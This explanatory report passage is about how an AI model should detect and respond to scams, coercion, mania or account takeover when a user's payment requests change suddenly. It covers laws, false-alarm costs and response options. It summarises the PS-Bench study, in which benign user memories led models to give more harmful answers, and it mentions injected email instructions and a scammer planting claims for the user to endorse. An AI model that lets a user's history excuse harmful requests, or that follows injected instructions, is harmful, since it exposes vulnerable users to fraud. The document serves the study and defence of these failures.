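CAPTURE and SAFE-Mem give special weight to what the user personally confirms. Li, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that someone can persuade a user to endorse a planted claim, which then gains the user's authority. The false consular official could get Maria's confirmation this way.

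## When the real user has been deceived, coerced or is unwell

If the false consular official has tricked Maria into believing that her brother needs bail, she will answer every identity question truthfully and pass every check, but she will still be sending money to a criminal.

Banks call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud, or an authorised-payment scam. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) defines it as any scam that persuades a consumer to authorise a payment to an account outside their control, when the recipient or the purpose is not the one they intended.

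According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8 percent of the scams reported in the first half of 2026. In most cases the scammers never gained direct control of an account.

The brief also describes a real version of the bail story. A caller posing as an immigration officer or airline employee tells the victim that someone has misused their details, then passes the call to a supposed foreign police officer, who demands money for an investigation or bail. About 79 of the 1,363 official-impersonation scams reported in six months (5.8 percent) were of this kind. In the usual version, the first caller claims to be from a bank or phone company and asks about a suspicious card payment. When the victim denies making it, a second caller, a supposed government official, accuses them of money laundering and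 tells them to move their savings to a "safety account". Victims of official impersonation lost an average of 66,643 Singapore dollars.

### Why takeover detection fails

A takeover detector only tests whether the owner or a stranger is using the account. When the owner is using it but has been deceived, coerced or is unwell, a low risk score is correct but doesn't protect her money.

A scammer can also get the victim to retrain the assistant's profile of the victim's normal behaviour. Investment scams cost victims in Singapore 169.8 million Singapore dollars in six months, more than any other type of scam. Victims typically join a chat group in which a "mentor" gives tips and other scammers, posing as members, praise the results. A fake website then shows the victims' money growing, and some victims receive small real payouts before they deposit larger sums. If the assistant adds each payee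 the owner approves by fingerprint to the profile, it would treat the mentor's account as familiar long before the largest transfer.

Singapore's major banks have begun to help customers verify callers. When a bank phones a customer, its app shows a notification, so a call claiming to be from the bank is suspect without one. Maria has no such check for someone claiming to be a consular official, but she could hang up and call the consulate on a number she looked up herself.

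### Signs in the conversation

An assistant may know things about a payment that the bank doesn't. Maria may have asked it over the previous week whether foreign courts accept bail by bank transfer, or how to raise her daily payment limit. FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, quotes the FBI in *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) as describing one of scammers' most common tactics as "a false sense of urgency or isolation".

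Urgency is a weaker sign of a scam than secrecy, because real emergencies are urgent too. The undertaker's bill is urgent, for example, but an undertaker has no reason to ask Maria to hide it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 1,000 large payments to new payees is a scam, and that 80 percent of scam victims mention a deadline, compared with 40 percent of other payers. A deadline then moves the odds against a scam from 999 to 1 to about 500 to 1. If 40 percent of victims, but only 0.5 percent of other payers, mention being told to keep the payment from their family or bank, secrecy alone brings the odds down to about 12 to 1. The two signs together bring them to about 6 to 1 if they are independent. The payment is still probably genuine, but the assistant now has a good reason to ask about it.

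A new adviser is another sign, especially if the adviser contacted the user first and nobody else in the user's life has met them. People do find real advisers online, so it helps to ask who approached whom.

A reason that sounds rehearsed is harder to judge. A scammer may have told the victim what to say if the bank asks, and a coached answer tends to be fluent but short on detail. Maria's account of her brother's death might also sound rehearsed after she has told it to six relatives. Asking about an ordinary detail, such as how she chose the undertaker, would help more than asking whether the payment is a scam, because a victim who trusts the scammer will sincerely answer no.

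### Threats and illness

A person acting under threats usually knows something is wrong but can't safely say so. If Maria's partner is standing over her dictating, he can read the assistant's replies too. Asking "Is someone forcing you to do this?" could put her in danger, and so could noting the suspicion in a memory list he can open. The assistant reveals less if it gives a neutral reason for a check, such as a limit that applies to every large payment to a new payee.

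Such a partner may also be the emergency contact. American brokerage firms ask customers to name a trusted contact to call if the firm suspects exploitation, and in a 2024 survey 42 percent of investors said they had named one. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, which covers holds on these customers' money, lets the firm avoid notifying a contact it reasonably believes is involved in the exploitation. An assistant that automatically alerted the nearest relative would need the same exception.

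Mania can cause a sudden change of goals without anyone deceiving or threatening the user. A manic episode is a period, usually of a week or more, of abnormally high mood and energy. People in an episode often sleep very little, talk fast and start many projects at once, and psychiatrists count spending sprees and reckless investments among the symptoms. During an episode, Maria might give up teaching at 3 a.m. and put her savings into a restaurant, and she may never have felt more certain.

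The assistant would see the user's pace change as well as their plans, with messages through several nights in a row and a new scheme every few hours. Jet lag or a new baby can also keep people up at night, and these signs are no basis for a diagnosis. The assistant also may not know about earlier episodes if its memory leaves out health information.

A user who has had such episodes could give the assistant instructions while she is well, such as to hold any payment above 500 euros for three days if she has been writing through the night. The instructions would also have to limit how she could cancel them, because she would probably want to do so during an episode. If cancelling also took three days, she could still change her mind, but not within a single night.

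### Three laws on holding a genuine customer's payment

Banks faced this problem before AI assistants did, and three countries have rules for it. HM Treasury set the British rule in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. Singapore's law came into force in July 2025, and the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) sets out its terms. The American rule is FINRA's Rule 2165.

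| | United Kingdom | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Anyone making a payment in sterling within the UK | Any individual likely to pay a scammer | Brokerage customers aged 65 or over, and adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests |
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer | Reasonable belief that the person will give money to a scammer and needs the order for protection | Reasonable belief that someone is financially exploiting the customer |
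| Who decides | The payer's bank or payment firm | A police officer | The brokerage firm |
| What stops | The suspicious payment | Transfers, cash machines and credit at the seven main banks | The suspicious withdrawal or trade |
| Maximum length | End of the fourth business day after the order | 30 days, with up to five extensions of 30 days | 55 business days, unless an authority or court extends it |

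The British and American rules permit a hold but do not require one. A British bank must tell the payer about the delay and the reasons by the end of the next business day, unless doing so would be unlawful. An American firm can hold the money for 15 business days, another 10 if its own review supports the suspicion, and a further 30 if it has also reported the matter to an authority or court.

The three rules differ most on threats. America's Rule 2165 explicitly covers control gained through "deception, intimidation or undue influence", so it could apply to a threatening partner. The British wording does not clearly cover threats that involve no dishonesty, and Singapore's law is about scammers. None of the three allows a hold just because the customer is unwell. A manic customer might count as impaired under Rule 2165, but the firm would still need to believe that someone was exploiting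 her.

Maria's transfer shows how narrow the rules are. If her account were British, the delay rule would not cover the payment, because it is in euros and going to another country. If she had an American brokerage account, Rule 2165 would not cover her, because she is too young, unless the firm believed an impairment left her unable to protect herself.

None of the rules treats the fact that a payment is unusual as enough reason to hold it, either. The *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, says an unusual transaction is only a basis for initial inquiry. Suspicion must rest on objective facts. An assistant that held Maria's money simply because the payment didn't fit her profile would apply a lower standard than British law requires of a bank.

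The guidance also allows a bank to use the delay to talk the customer out of paying. Firms had pointed out that if a bank refuses a payment, a victim who trusts the fraudster can make it through another bank. Singapore prevents this by sending each order to all seven main banks, which makes its approach far more intrusive. The police may issue an order only as a last resort, after other attempts to convince the person have failed. The customer can apply to the police for living expenses and appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

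### What the holds have achieved

Singapore's police had issued 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They lifted one because they judged that the person was no longer at risk, and two lasted for the legal maximum period. The other nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests.

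The twelve orders are very few compared with the 16,821 scams reported in the first half of 2026, as expected for a last resort. Two orders ran to the limit, which suggests that some victims keep believing the scam through about six months of outside pressure. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* mentions a 64-year-old woman who gave 400,000 Singapore dollars to a supposed lover, a case cited in support of the law.

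In a 2020 FINRA survey of American firms, about 53 percent of respondents had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. For matters that took longer, 59 percent of firms reported an average of 51 to 100 business days. In August 2026 FINRA asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve a maximum of 145 business days, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). FINRA also proposed a separate delay of up to 10 business days for adult customers of any age if a firm reasonably believes they are the target of fraud.

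Britain has better data on scams, but none that isolates the effect of the delays. Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of authorised-payment scams was about 21 percent lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023. But banks also became liable for reimbursing most victims in October 2024. Frontier Economics was evaluating that policy and put the delay law outside the scope of its work, so the fall can't be credited to the delays. The evaluation also had no comparison group, since the reimbursement policy applied to all firms at once, and it could not yet count slow scams whose victims had not come forward.

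### Whether warnings and questions work

The same evaluation found no evidence that changes in consumers' behaviour had affected the level of reported fraud. Banks had strengthened their controls, and the largest falls came at firms that had started with the highest fraud rates. This suggests that the improvement came mainly from what banks did.

Singapore's police report that they and their partners prevented at least 127.1 million Singapore dollars of losses in the first half of 2026 by intervening with victims at various stages of a scam. Victims lost 410.6 million in the same period. The amount prevented is an estimate, because nobody can observe what the victims would otherwise have paid, and some might have stopped by themselves.

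None of the British, Singaporean or American figures comes from a controlled trial, so we can't tell from them how many victims a warning stops, or whether a question works better than a statement. A bank could learn more by identifying several thousand suspicious payments, giving a randomly chosen half of the customers a warning or a set of questions, and comparing how much each half went on to lose.

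Indirect evidence favours some designs over others. FINRA cites research suggesting that strong emotion makes people more susceptible to fraud, which supports a pause before the payment. It also cites research indicating that knowing about a specific scam can protect people from losing money. On that evidence, telling Maria that criminals pose as foreign police and demand bail by transfer should help more than a general fraud warning. She could compare that description with the call she has just had, provided the scammer has not already warned her that the bank would say this.

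### Judging a change by how it came about

Every hold temporarily overrides what the customer says she wants. FINRA accepts that some investors may feel the loss of autonomy outweighs any protection. Chris Iacovella, who heads an American securities industry association, objected to "months-long freezes" for customers who have done nothing wrong.

One way to decide when interference is justified is to ask how the person reached the decision. If she had true information and time to think, and nobody threatened her, the decision is hers even if it is foolish. Philosophers use the term soft paternalism for interference that only makes sure a choice is informed and voluntary. Similarly, under English law on mental capacity, an unwise decision is not enough to show that someone is unable to decide. The three payment rules are close to this view because each requires suspicion of wrongdoing by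 somebody else.

The opposing view, hard paternalism, also takes the result of a decision into account. Its supporters argue that other people may step in if the harm is severe and irreversible, even when the decision was informed and free. A person can recover from wasting 40 euros, for example, but may regret giving away her home for decades.

Suppose that six weeks after the funeral, Maria asks her assistant to give her entire savings, 30,000 euros, to the mountain rescue service that tried to save her brother. On the first view, the assistant should check that the service exists, that the account belongs to it, and that nobody has told her something untrue, such as that the family owes the cost of the search. If so, it should go ahead, because the choice is still her own even though grief has changed what matters to her.

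It is hard to set the right amount of "time to think", because six weeks may be plenty for one person and too little for another. If the assistant keeps waiting until Maria wants what she wanted before the death, it is judging her decision after all. A waiting period fixed in advance avoids this, because she knows that the same request will go through when it ends.

On the second view, the assistant might refuse, or offer to send a tenth now and the rest in a year. That could spare her real hardship. But the same reasoning would let it obstruct a hasty marriage or a resignation from a secure job. It would also judge what is wise largely from a profile built while she was saving to become a teacher, so it would be enforcing her old goals against her new ones.

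The size of the possible harm should affect how carefully the assistant checks more than what Maria is allowed to do. A gift of 40 euros needs no check. For a gift of 30,000 euros, the assistant could verify the recipient, tell her plainly what she would have left to live on, and ask her to confirm on another day. If she still wants to give the money away, the first view is stronger.

Mania is a harder test for the first view, because a manic person may have accurate information, face no threat and have thought about little besides her new goal for days. The view must therefore also require that the person can weigh what she knows. This condition is easy to abuse, since anyone who makes a strange choice can seem not to meet it. Evidence that a user doesn't meet it should come from something other than the choice itself, such as several sleepless nights or her description of how her earlier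 episodes began.

### When a sad history makes a bad request look justified

Knowing about the death helps an assistant understand why Maria has changed, but it may also make it too willing to help. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, using a benchmark named PS-Bench. They gave assistants harmful requests that a model should refuse, with and without memories of the user's ordinary life. The memories were true within each simulated life and contained nothing harmful.

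Across five language models and five memory systems, memories raised the rate of harmful answers by between 15.8 and 243.7 percent in relative terms. The smallest increase was with GPT-4o-mini, from 23.1 to 26.8 percent of requests, and the largest was with DeepSeek-V3.2, from 9.0 to 30.9 percent. For requests about financial crime or harmful financial advice, GPT-4o's rate rose from 5 percent to between 20 and 26 percent, depending on the memory system. For requests about self-harm, DeepSeek's rate rose from 1 percent to between 20 and 40 percent.

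Guo and colleagues use the term "intent legitimation" for the effect in which harmless background leads the model to read an innocent purpose into a harmful request. To find out which memories caused it, they added conversations on a single theme, such as loneliness, illness or money trouble. Harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the request, so the content of the memories mattered more than the amount.

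They then rewrote the requests to sound like something each simulated user might say. Without memories, the rewritten requests succeeded about as often as the originals. With memories, they succeeded much more often. The increase was largest for Deborah, who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and smallest for Evan, whose conversations were mostly about daily routine. Guo and colleagues also found that, in one small model, adding memories moved the internal representation of harmful requests towards that of harmless ones.

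PS-Bench does not test scams. Its requests are openly harmful, whereas a request to pay an undertaker is harmful only if the undertaker is an impostor. The histories were partly synthetic, each request was presented on its own, and the assistants had no tools for sending money. The models were also much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

An assistant could make the same mistake with a payment, though. Once Maria's assistant knows that her brother died abroad, almost any request to send money there seems reasonable, including one prompted by a criminal who read the death notice. Her loss explains why she would want to pay, but it isn't evidence that the payee is genuine. An assistant that treats it as evidence will be most lenient with her when she is easiest to deceive.

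To reduce harmful answers, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini pick out memories that might make a request look justified, then reminded it not to use personal information to excuse the request. Harmful answers fell by about 27 percent on average across three memory systems. With two of these, the rate dropped from above 28 percent to below 20, lower than the 23 percent rate without memories, and the model used memory almost as well as before for ordinary questions. With the third, harmful answers fell less and accuracy on ordinary questions dropped by almost a fifth.

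An assistant could apply the same idea to payments by first assessing the payee as if it knew nothing about the user's life, then using her history only to decide how to speak to her. It would then check the undertaker's account as carefully for Maria as for a stranger, and could do so without making her explain her brother's death again.

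## What false alarms cost

Checking the undertaker's account number takes Maria a minute. If her assistant blocks the payment or locks her account instead, she may have to arrange a funeral abroad without money. Most people who are checked or blocked like this are honest, because alarms about rare events are usually false.

### Why most alarms are wrong

In a hypothetical example, a million people each use an assistant for one month. Thieves take over 100 of the accounts, and 30,000 owners make a sharp but genuine change in what they ask for. A detector catches 95 percent of the takeovers, flags 10 percent of the genuine changes and flags nothing else.

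| | Total | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Genuine sharp changes | 30,000 | 3,000 | 27,000 |
| Ordinary months | 969,900 | 0 | 969,900 |

Of the 3,095 alarms, 95 (about 3 percent) are correct. Catching all 100 thieves would raise that share only to 3.2 percent. Flagging 1 percent of genuine changes instead of 10 percent would raise it to 24 percent. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one in 316 genuine changes.

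Both starting figures could be too low. The HorizonBench survey's rate of about two large changes per person per year would give 167,000 changes in a million user-months, although many would never appear as an abrupt request. Google's rate of nine manual hijackings a day per million users would give about 270 takeovers a month. With 270 takeovers and 30,000 genuine changes, about 8 percent of alarms would be correct.

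In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about programs that watch computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log entries a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten entries each, so the chance that a given entry belongs to an intrusion, P(I), is 0.00002. If A stands for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are right:

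P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(not I)·P(A|not I)]

The false alarm rate, P(A|not I), is weighted by 0.99998, the share of entries that are innocent, while the detection rate, P(A|I), is weighted by 0.00002, the share that are intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one innocent entry in 100,000, 66 percent of its alarms are right. If it catches 70 percent of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58 percent are right. With a false alarm on one innocent entry in 1,000, about 2 percent of alarms are right, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

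Axelsson concedes that his figures may apply less well to detecting stolen identities, because he assumes that each attack produces only one short burst of evidence. That assumption does fit a thief who makes one transfer and leaves.

### When a check is worth its cost

An alarm that is right 3 percent of the time can still be useful, depending on what the assistant does about it. Let p be the probability that a request comes from an attacker, C the cost of troubling a genuine user, and L the loss that an intervention prevents. If the assistant does nothing, the expected loss is pL. If it intervenes, and the intervention always stops an attack, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. Intervening is therefore better when

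pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + L)

Suppose the loss L from a fraudulent payment is 4,000 euros, blocking a genuine payment costs the user 200 euros in trouble and delay, and confirming it takes 2 euros' worth of the user's time. Blocking then makes sense only if the probability of fraud, p, is above 4.8 percent, while asking for confirmation makes sense above 0.05 percent. If p is 3 percent, the assistant should ask for confirmation rather than block the payment.

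The difference is large over a million user-months. The table assumes that every takeover and every sharp change involves one payment of 4,000 euros, and that either step would stop a thief.

| Policy | Lost to thieves | Cost to genuine users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | €400,000 | €0 | €400,000 |
| Block after every alarm | €20,000 | €600,000 | €620,000 |
| Confirm after every alarm | €20,000 | €6,000 | €26,000 |
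| Confirm every sharp change | €0 | €60,000 | €60,000 |

Blocking after every alarm does more harm than having no detector. Asking the user to confirm after every alarm does less than half as much harm as asking after every sharp change, so the detector is worth having even though 97 percent of its alarms are false. When a sharp change raises no alarm, the chance that a thief made it is 5 in 27,005, or about 0.02 percent, which is too low to justify asking the user to confirm.

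The rule also gives a minimum payment for each response, because the response is worthwhile only when L exceeds C(1 − p)/p. With the same detector, blocking is worthwhile for payments above about 6,300 euros, and asking for confirmation is worthwhile above about 63 euros.

These results assume that both steps would stop the attack. But a thief holding Maria's phone can confirm the payment himself. If a confirmation stops only a share s of attacks, the threshold becomes C/(C + sL). Even if s is 10 percent, the threshold for a 4,000-euro payment is 0.5 percent, so asking is still better than doing nothing, but it may no longer be better than blocking. If p were 20 percent, blocking would be better unless a confirmation stopped at least 80 percent of attacks.

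*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for computer networks. Acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper therefore analyses policies with a waiting time before the response.

### What one bank's false alarms cost

Banks can estimate C and L from real data because they record every payment and customers later report the fraudulent ones. For *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017), Wedge, Kanter and colleagues worked with the Spanish bank BBVA on about 900 million card transactions made over three years. Roughly one in 7,400 was fraudulent.

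BBVA's existing system assessed each payment from its own details, such as the amount and the type of shop. Wedge and colleagues added the card's history, including its average payment, the usual time between payments and the number of countries where the customer had used it. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learned which patterns were associated with fraud. The researchers compared the two systems on 1.852 million transactions and tuned their own in two ways.

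| | BBVA's system | With card history, first tuning | With card history, second tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 289,124 | 53,592 | 133,254 |
| Frauds missed | 4,741 | 5,247 | 4,729 |
| Cost of false alarms | €319,422 | €39,342 | €183,503 |
| Cost of missed frauds | €125,138 | €638,941 | €71,564 |
| Total cost | €444,560 | €678,283 | €255,066 |

The first tuning aimed to catch at least 89 percent of frauds with as few false alarms as possible. It cut false alarms by more than four-fifths but raised the total cost by half. It missed only about 500 more frauds than BBVA's system, but the ones it missed were much larger. For the second tuning, Wedge and colleagues multiplied each payment's probability of fraud by its amount before applying the threshold (pL instead of p). This produced more false alarms than the first tuning but caught the expensive frauds. Compared with BBVA's system,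 it still cut false alarms by 54 percent and saved about 190,000 euros.

Even after this improvement, only about 22 percent of alarms were correct, up from 12 percent. The figure would be lower across all the bank's customers, because the test included only cards that had been used for fraud at some point, which made fraud far more common than usual.

Wedge and colleagues counted only what false alarms cost the bank, not how they affected customers. They assumed that half of the wrongly flagged payments would never go through on that card, and that the bank would lose a 1.75 percent fee on those. The payments that BBVA's system wrongly flagged averaged about 126 euros, so each false alarm cost the bank an estimated 1.10 euros on average.

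With C at 1.10 euros and L at 4,000, a bank should block any payment with more than a 0.03 percent chance of being fraudulent. If C is instead Maria's cost of 200 euros, the threshold rises to 4.8 percent. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore block payments far more readily than its customers would want. An AI company would do the same if it feared blame for a theft but did not have to pay for a delayed funeral.

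### Wrongly declined payments

Companies have some reason to care about false alarms, because they can lose customers over them. Wedge and colleagues cite a 2015 report by the research firm Javelin, in which 26 percent of shoppers who had a card declined then bought less from that merchant and 32 percent stopped buying there. Javelin put the value of wrongly blocked sales at $118 billion and actual card fraud at $9 billion. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since a blocked sale is not a complete loss if the shopper pays with another card.

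Customers also leave after real fraud. According to the trade magazine Digital Transactions, Javelin found that half of consumers whose accounts are defrauded use the card less and 45 percent stop using it.

More recent figures suggest that declined payments are still common but that most people tolerate them. American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks* reports an October 2025 Javelin survey of 5,000 consumers. One in five had had a card payment declined for suspected fraud in the previous 12 months, and 70 percent of those thought such declines were necessary. Javelin's lead fraud analyst concluded that people accept more inconvenience than banks realise. However, the survey did not separate wrongly declined payments from fraudulent ones, and a decline does little harm to someone who can pay with another card.

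Online shops also refuse genuine orders, which the industry calls "customer insults". In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), 65 percent of merchants estimated that they wrongly dispute between 2 and 10 percent of orders, with most estimates towards the lower end. Fewer merchants than a year earlier put the rate at 2 percent or less, so the problem may be growing. These are estimates, and a shop that refuses an order often can't find out whether it was genuine.

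### When people stop reading the question

A single confirmation is a small interruption for Maria, but repeated false alarms make people less careful about the next one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. Claude Code is a programming assistant that used to ask permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 percent of its requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

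A test with dangerous commands gives a better measure. The software site Hyrax reports that people in Anthropic's test caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during the session. Fatigue would explain the decline in people's performance if the later commands were no harder to judge, but it doesn't explain why they missed about five in six dangerous commands early in the session.

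If account owners were that inattentive, confirmations would stop only 13 of the 95 thieves who set off an alarm in the million user-months. The total cost of confirming after every alarm would be about 354,000 euros instead of 26,000, not much better than doing nothing. People probably look harder at a 4,000-euro payment than at a line of code. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, so they seem to read some requests carefully. That favours asking rarely, and about a whole decision instead of each small step.

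Professional staff have the same difficulty. Axelsson found no experiments on how security officers respond to false alarms, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggest that most operators stop trusting a warning system by the time half its alarms are false. He also cites security advice from 1948 that guards who are used to false alarms respond less carefully to a real one. If an AI company sent all 3,095 alarms to human reviewers, the reviewers would see about 32 honest users for every thief and might soon start approving the thieves too.

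### Who gets the false alarms

In the million user-months, a genuine user has a 0.3 percent chance of a false alarm in a given month. That average combines a zero chance for people whose requests stay much the same with a 10 percent chance for the 30,000 whose requests change sharply. If someone going through an upheaval makes five unusual requests in a month, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41 percent.

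The second group includes bereaved people like Maria and women who have left an abusive partner. It also includes people displaced by fire or war, who may have a new address, a borrowed phone and no documents. All of them are more likely than other users to set off an alarm, and they often need their money the same day.

An average cost of 200 euros per block can hide large differences between users. Suppose a block costs nine users out of ten 100 euros each, but costs the tenth 1,100 euros because she has nowhere else to sleep. For a payment of 4,000 euros, blocking is then justified if the alarm has more than a 2.4 percent chance of being right for the nine, but more than 22 percent for the tenth. An alarm that is right 3 percent of the time would justify blocking the nine, but blocking the tenth would do far more harm than good.

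Nobody appears to have published false alarm rates for bereaved people or for people who have left an abusive partner. The closest evidence comes from frozen bank accounts. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. Customers lost access to all their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average. A Reuters review of the bureau's complaints database had already found several customers reporting financial hardship after Wells Fargo unexpectedly froze or closed their accounts (Carrier Management, 2017).

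JD Supra, a legal news service, summarises another case, which was settled in July 2022. The CFPB alleged that a large national bank had used an inaccurate fraud filter to freeze accounts holding unemployment benefits, and had made it hard for people to unfreeze them. The bank, which the consultancy Klaros identifies as Bank of America, neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but had to compensate customers and pay penalties of $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million to a second regulator.

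These cases show how badly a freeze can hurt people with no other money. They can't be used to estimate how often an upheaval triggers an alarm, because the Wells Fargo filter screened for suspicious deposits, not changes in the customer's habits.

The remedies are still relevant to an assistant. The CFPB criticised Wells Fargo for freezing accounts "when lesser restraints were available". According to Klaros, Wells Fargo may no longer freeze an account if holding only the suspicious item would prevent further fraud, and Bank of America may not freeze one solely because of an automated filter. Klaros adds that every fraud rule produces some false alarms and that the regulator has not explained how many make a filter "faulty". In Maria's case, holding only the 4,000-euro transfer would let her pay for a hotel and a flight home, which reduces C without weakening protection of the transfer.

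### What a missed attack costs

Official figures on takeovers show that L varies even more than C. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, covers card accounts that criminals took over and fraud through online, mobile and telephone banking. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers account takeovers that people and businesses reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The last column of the table below applies the decision rule to the average loss, with C set at 200 in the same currency.

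| Losses in 2025 | Cases | Total | Average | Block if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK card accounts taken over | 82,030 | £37.8 million | £461 | 30% |
| UK remote banking fraud | 37,646 | £104.4 million | £2,773 | 6.7% |
| Takeovers reported to the FBI | About 4,700 | $359.7 million | About $76,500 | 0.3% |

An alarm that is right 3 percent of the time would easily justify blocking a transfer of $76,500, but not a typical British victim's payment. The FBI's average is probably much higher than the average for all takeovers, because people are more likely to report large losses and because it includes businesses. The FBI's count of complaints is also uncertain. Its *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025), a public warning from November, reported more than 5,100 complaints and $262 million in losses since January. The later report has fewer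 complaints for a longer period, possibly because the FBI reclassified some of them.

According to the November warning, a missed attack is hard to undo because criminals quickly wire the money to accounts they control, many linked to cryptocurrency wallets, which makes it difficult to trace and recover. When they have tricked the owner into giving up login details, they nearly always change the password too. The owner is then locked out, as she would be after a false alarm, while the thief still has access.

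British losses would also be higher without the checks that cause false alarms. UK Finance reports that banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take, while £703.4 million got through. Losses from remote banking fraud fell 27 percent even though cases rose 11 percent. Banks bear most of the losses from card fraud because they refund almost all victims, but a wrongly blocked customer usually bears the consequences herself.

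None of these figures includes the loss of private information, which may be the most valuable thing in an assistant account. If an abusive man gets into his former partner's account, he may learn her new address from a request for directions. A false alarm could also do her unusually serious harm, because blocking the deposit on her new flat could leave her without a home. The assistant should therefore need strong evidence before blocking the payment, but much less to withhold her address until she has confirmed that she is the one asking.

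## Choosing a response: asking, confirming, delaying or going ahead

Maria's assistant can do a lot before it knows who is typing. If one person typed all three requests, the chance that this person is a thief is the same for each, but the harm a thief could do differs. Cancelling a magazine subscription that Maria can restart tomorrow would do little harm even if a thief asked for it, while sending 4,000 euros to a stranger could do a lot. The assistant should therefore judge each request rather than the person, and check only when the likely loss is large enough to justify the trouble. The same evidence can justify checking the payment but not the cancellation.

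An assistant that suspects Maria herself has a reason to hold back everything she asks for, including a hotel room for the night. In the inbox case, its suspicion would also be wrong, because she is the rightful user and only one email is hostile.

If the assistant judges each action separately, a thief can split a theft into steps that each look harmless, such as a new forwarding address today, a five-euro payment tomorrow and a large transfer on Friday. The assistant should judge related actions together, for instance by applying a payment limit to the week's total. Helping can also leak information. Finding a hotel for whoever is typing does no harm, but filling in Maria's passport number from a stored document might reveal it to an impostor.

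### Six responses in order of burden

| Response | Burden on the owner | What it can reveal | Who still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help and carry on | None | Nothing at the time | Everyone |
| Ask one question in the conversation | A sentence | An injection, an outdated memory, an ambiguous request | A thief, and usually a deceived or coerced owner |
| Prepare the action but leave the sending to the user | A tap | An injection, a wrong amount or payee | A thief, unless sending requires separate proof |
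| Confirm out of band | Minutes, or far longer without the old phone | A thief, or someone else using the account with permission | A deceived or coerced owner, a partner who has her phone |
| Delay | Hours or days | A thief, if the owner sees a notice; sometimes a scam or a manic episode | Anyone whose story outlasts the wait |
| Refuse | The whole task | Nothing | Nobody, including the owner |

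Asking the user to confirm a request can expose an injected instruction, because the account's owner can say they didn't make the request. It won't expose a thief who typed the request, because the thief will say yes. The question also has to say where the request came from. Suppose Maria is on holiday. If the assistant asks "Shall I make the 4,000-euro payment?", she may assume it means a bill she has forgotten. If it asks "There's a request to send 4,000 euros in an email from an address you've never written to. Were you expecting this?", she will probably say no. CAPTURE asks at most once in twelve turns because questions are a limited resource, so the assistant should keep them for cases in which the answer could change what it does.

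Preparing an action works similarly, since Maria sees the payee and the amount before anything leaves her account. It suits long jobs because the assistant can finish the other work and leave one item for her to send.

Out-of-band confirmation means checking a request through a separate channel that an attacker in the conversation probably does not control. It is the least disruptive of these responses that can tell Maria from a thief. The channel must have been set up before the behaviour changed, because a phone number added an hour ago may belong to the thief. Confirmation also helps if Maria's sister is typing, because Maria receives the message and can decide whether her permission covers this payment.

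A delay helps reveal what is behind a request only if someone can notice or check something in the meantime. Maria may see a notice about a payment she never requested, or call the real consulate and learn that her brother is not in custody. The notice should go to more than one place, because a thief with access to her email can delete it there. Legal holds on bank payments last days or weeks, but an assistant can often learn enough overnight.

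Refusing is appropriate when nobody with authority has made the request, as with the email in the inbox once Maria has disowned it. In other cases, refusing doesn't help establish what caused the change, and Maria can still make the payment through her bank's website.

### What login checks stop, and whom they keep out

How well confirmation works depends on the method. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) is one of the most detailed public measurements of how many attackers and how many owners each method stops. It covers fourteen kinds of challenge at Google, where a challenge is an extra proof of identity requested after a suspicious login or an attempt to recover an account.

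Their attack data cover more than 350,000 hijacking attempts. Automated programs made 300,000, and phishers, who trick people into typing their passwords into fake pages, made 50,867. The remaining 453 came from targeted attacks on 214 accounts. The researchers measured the burden on owners using 1.2 million challenges to legitimate users.

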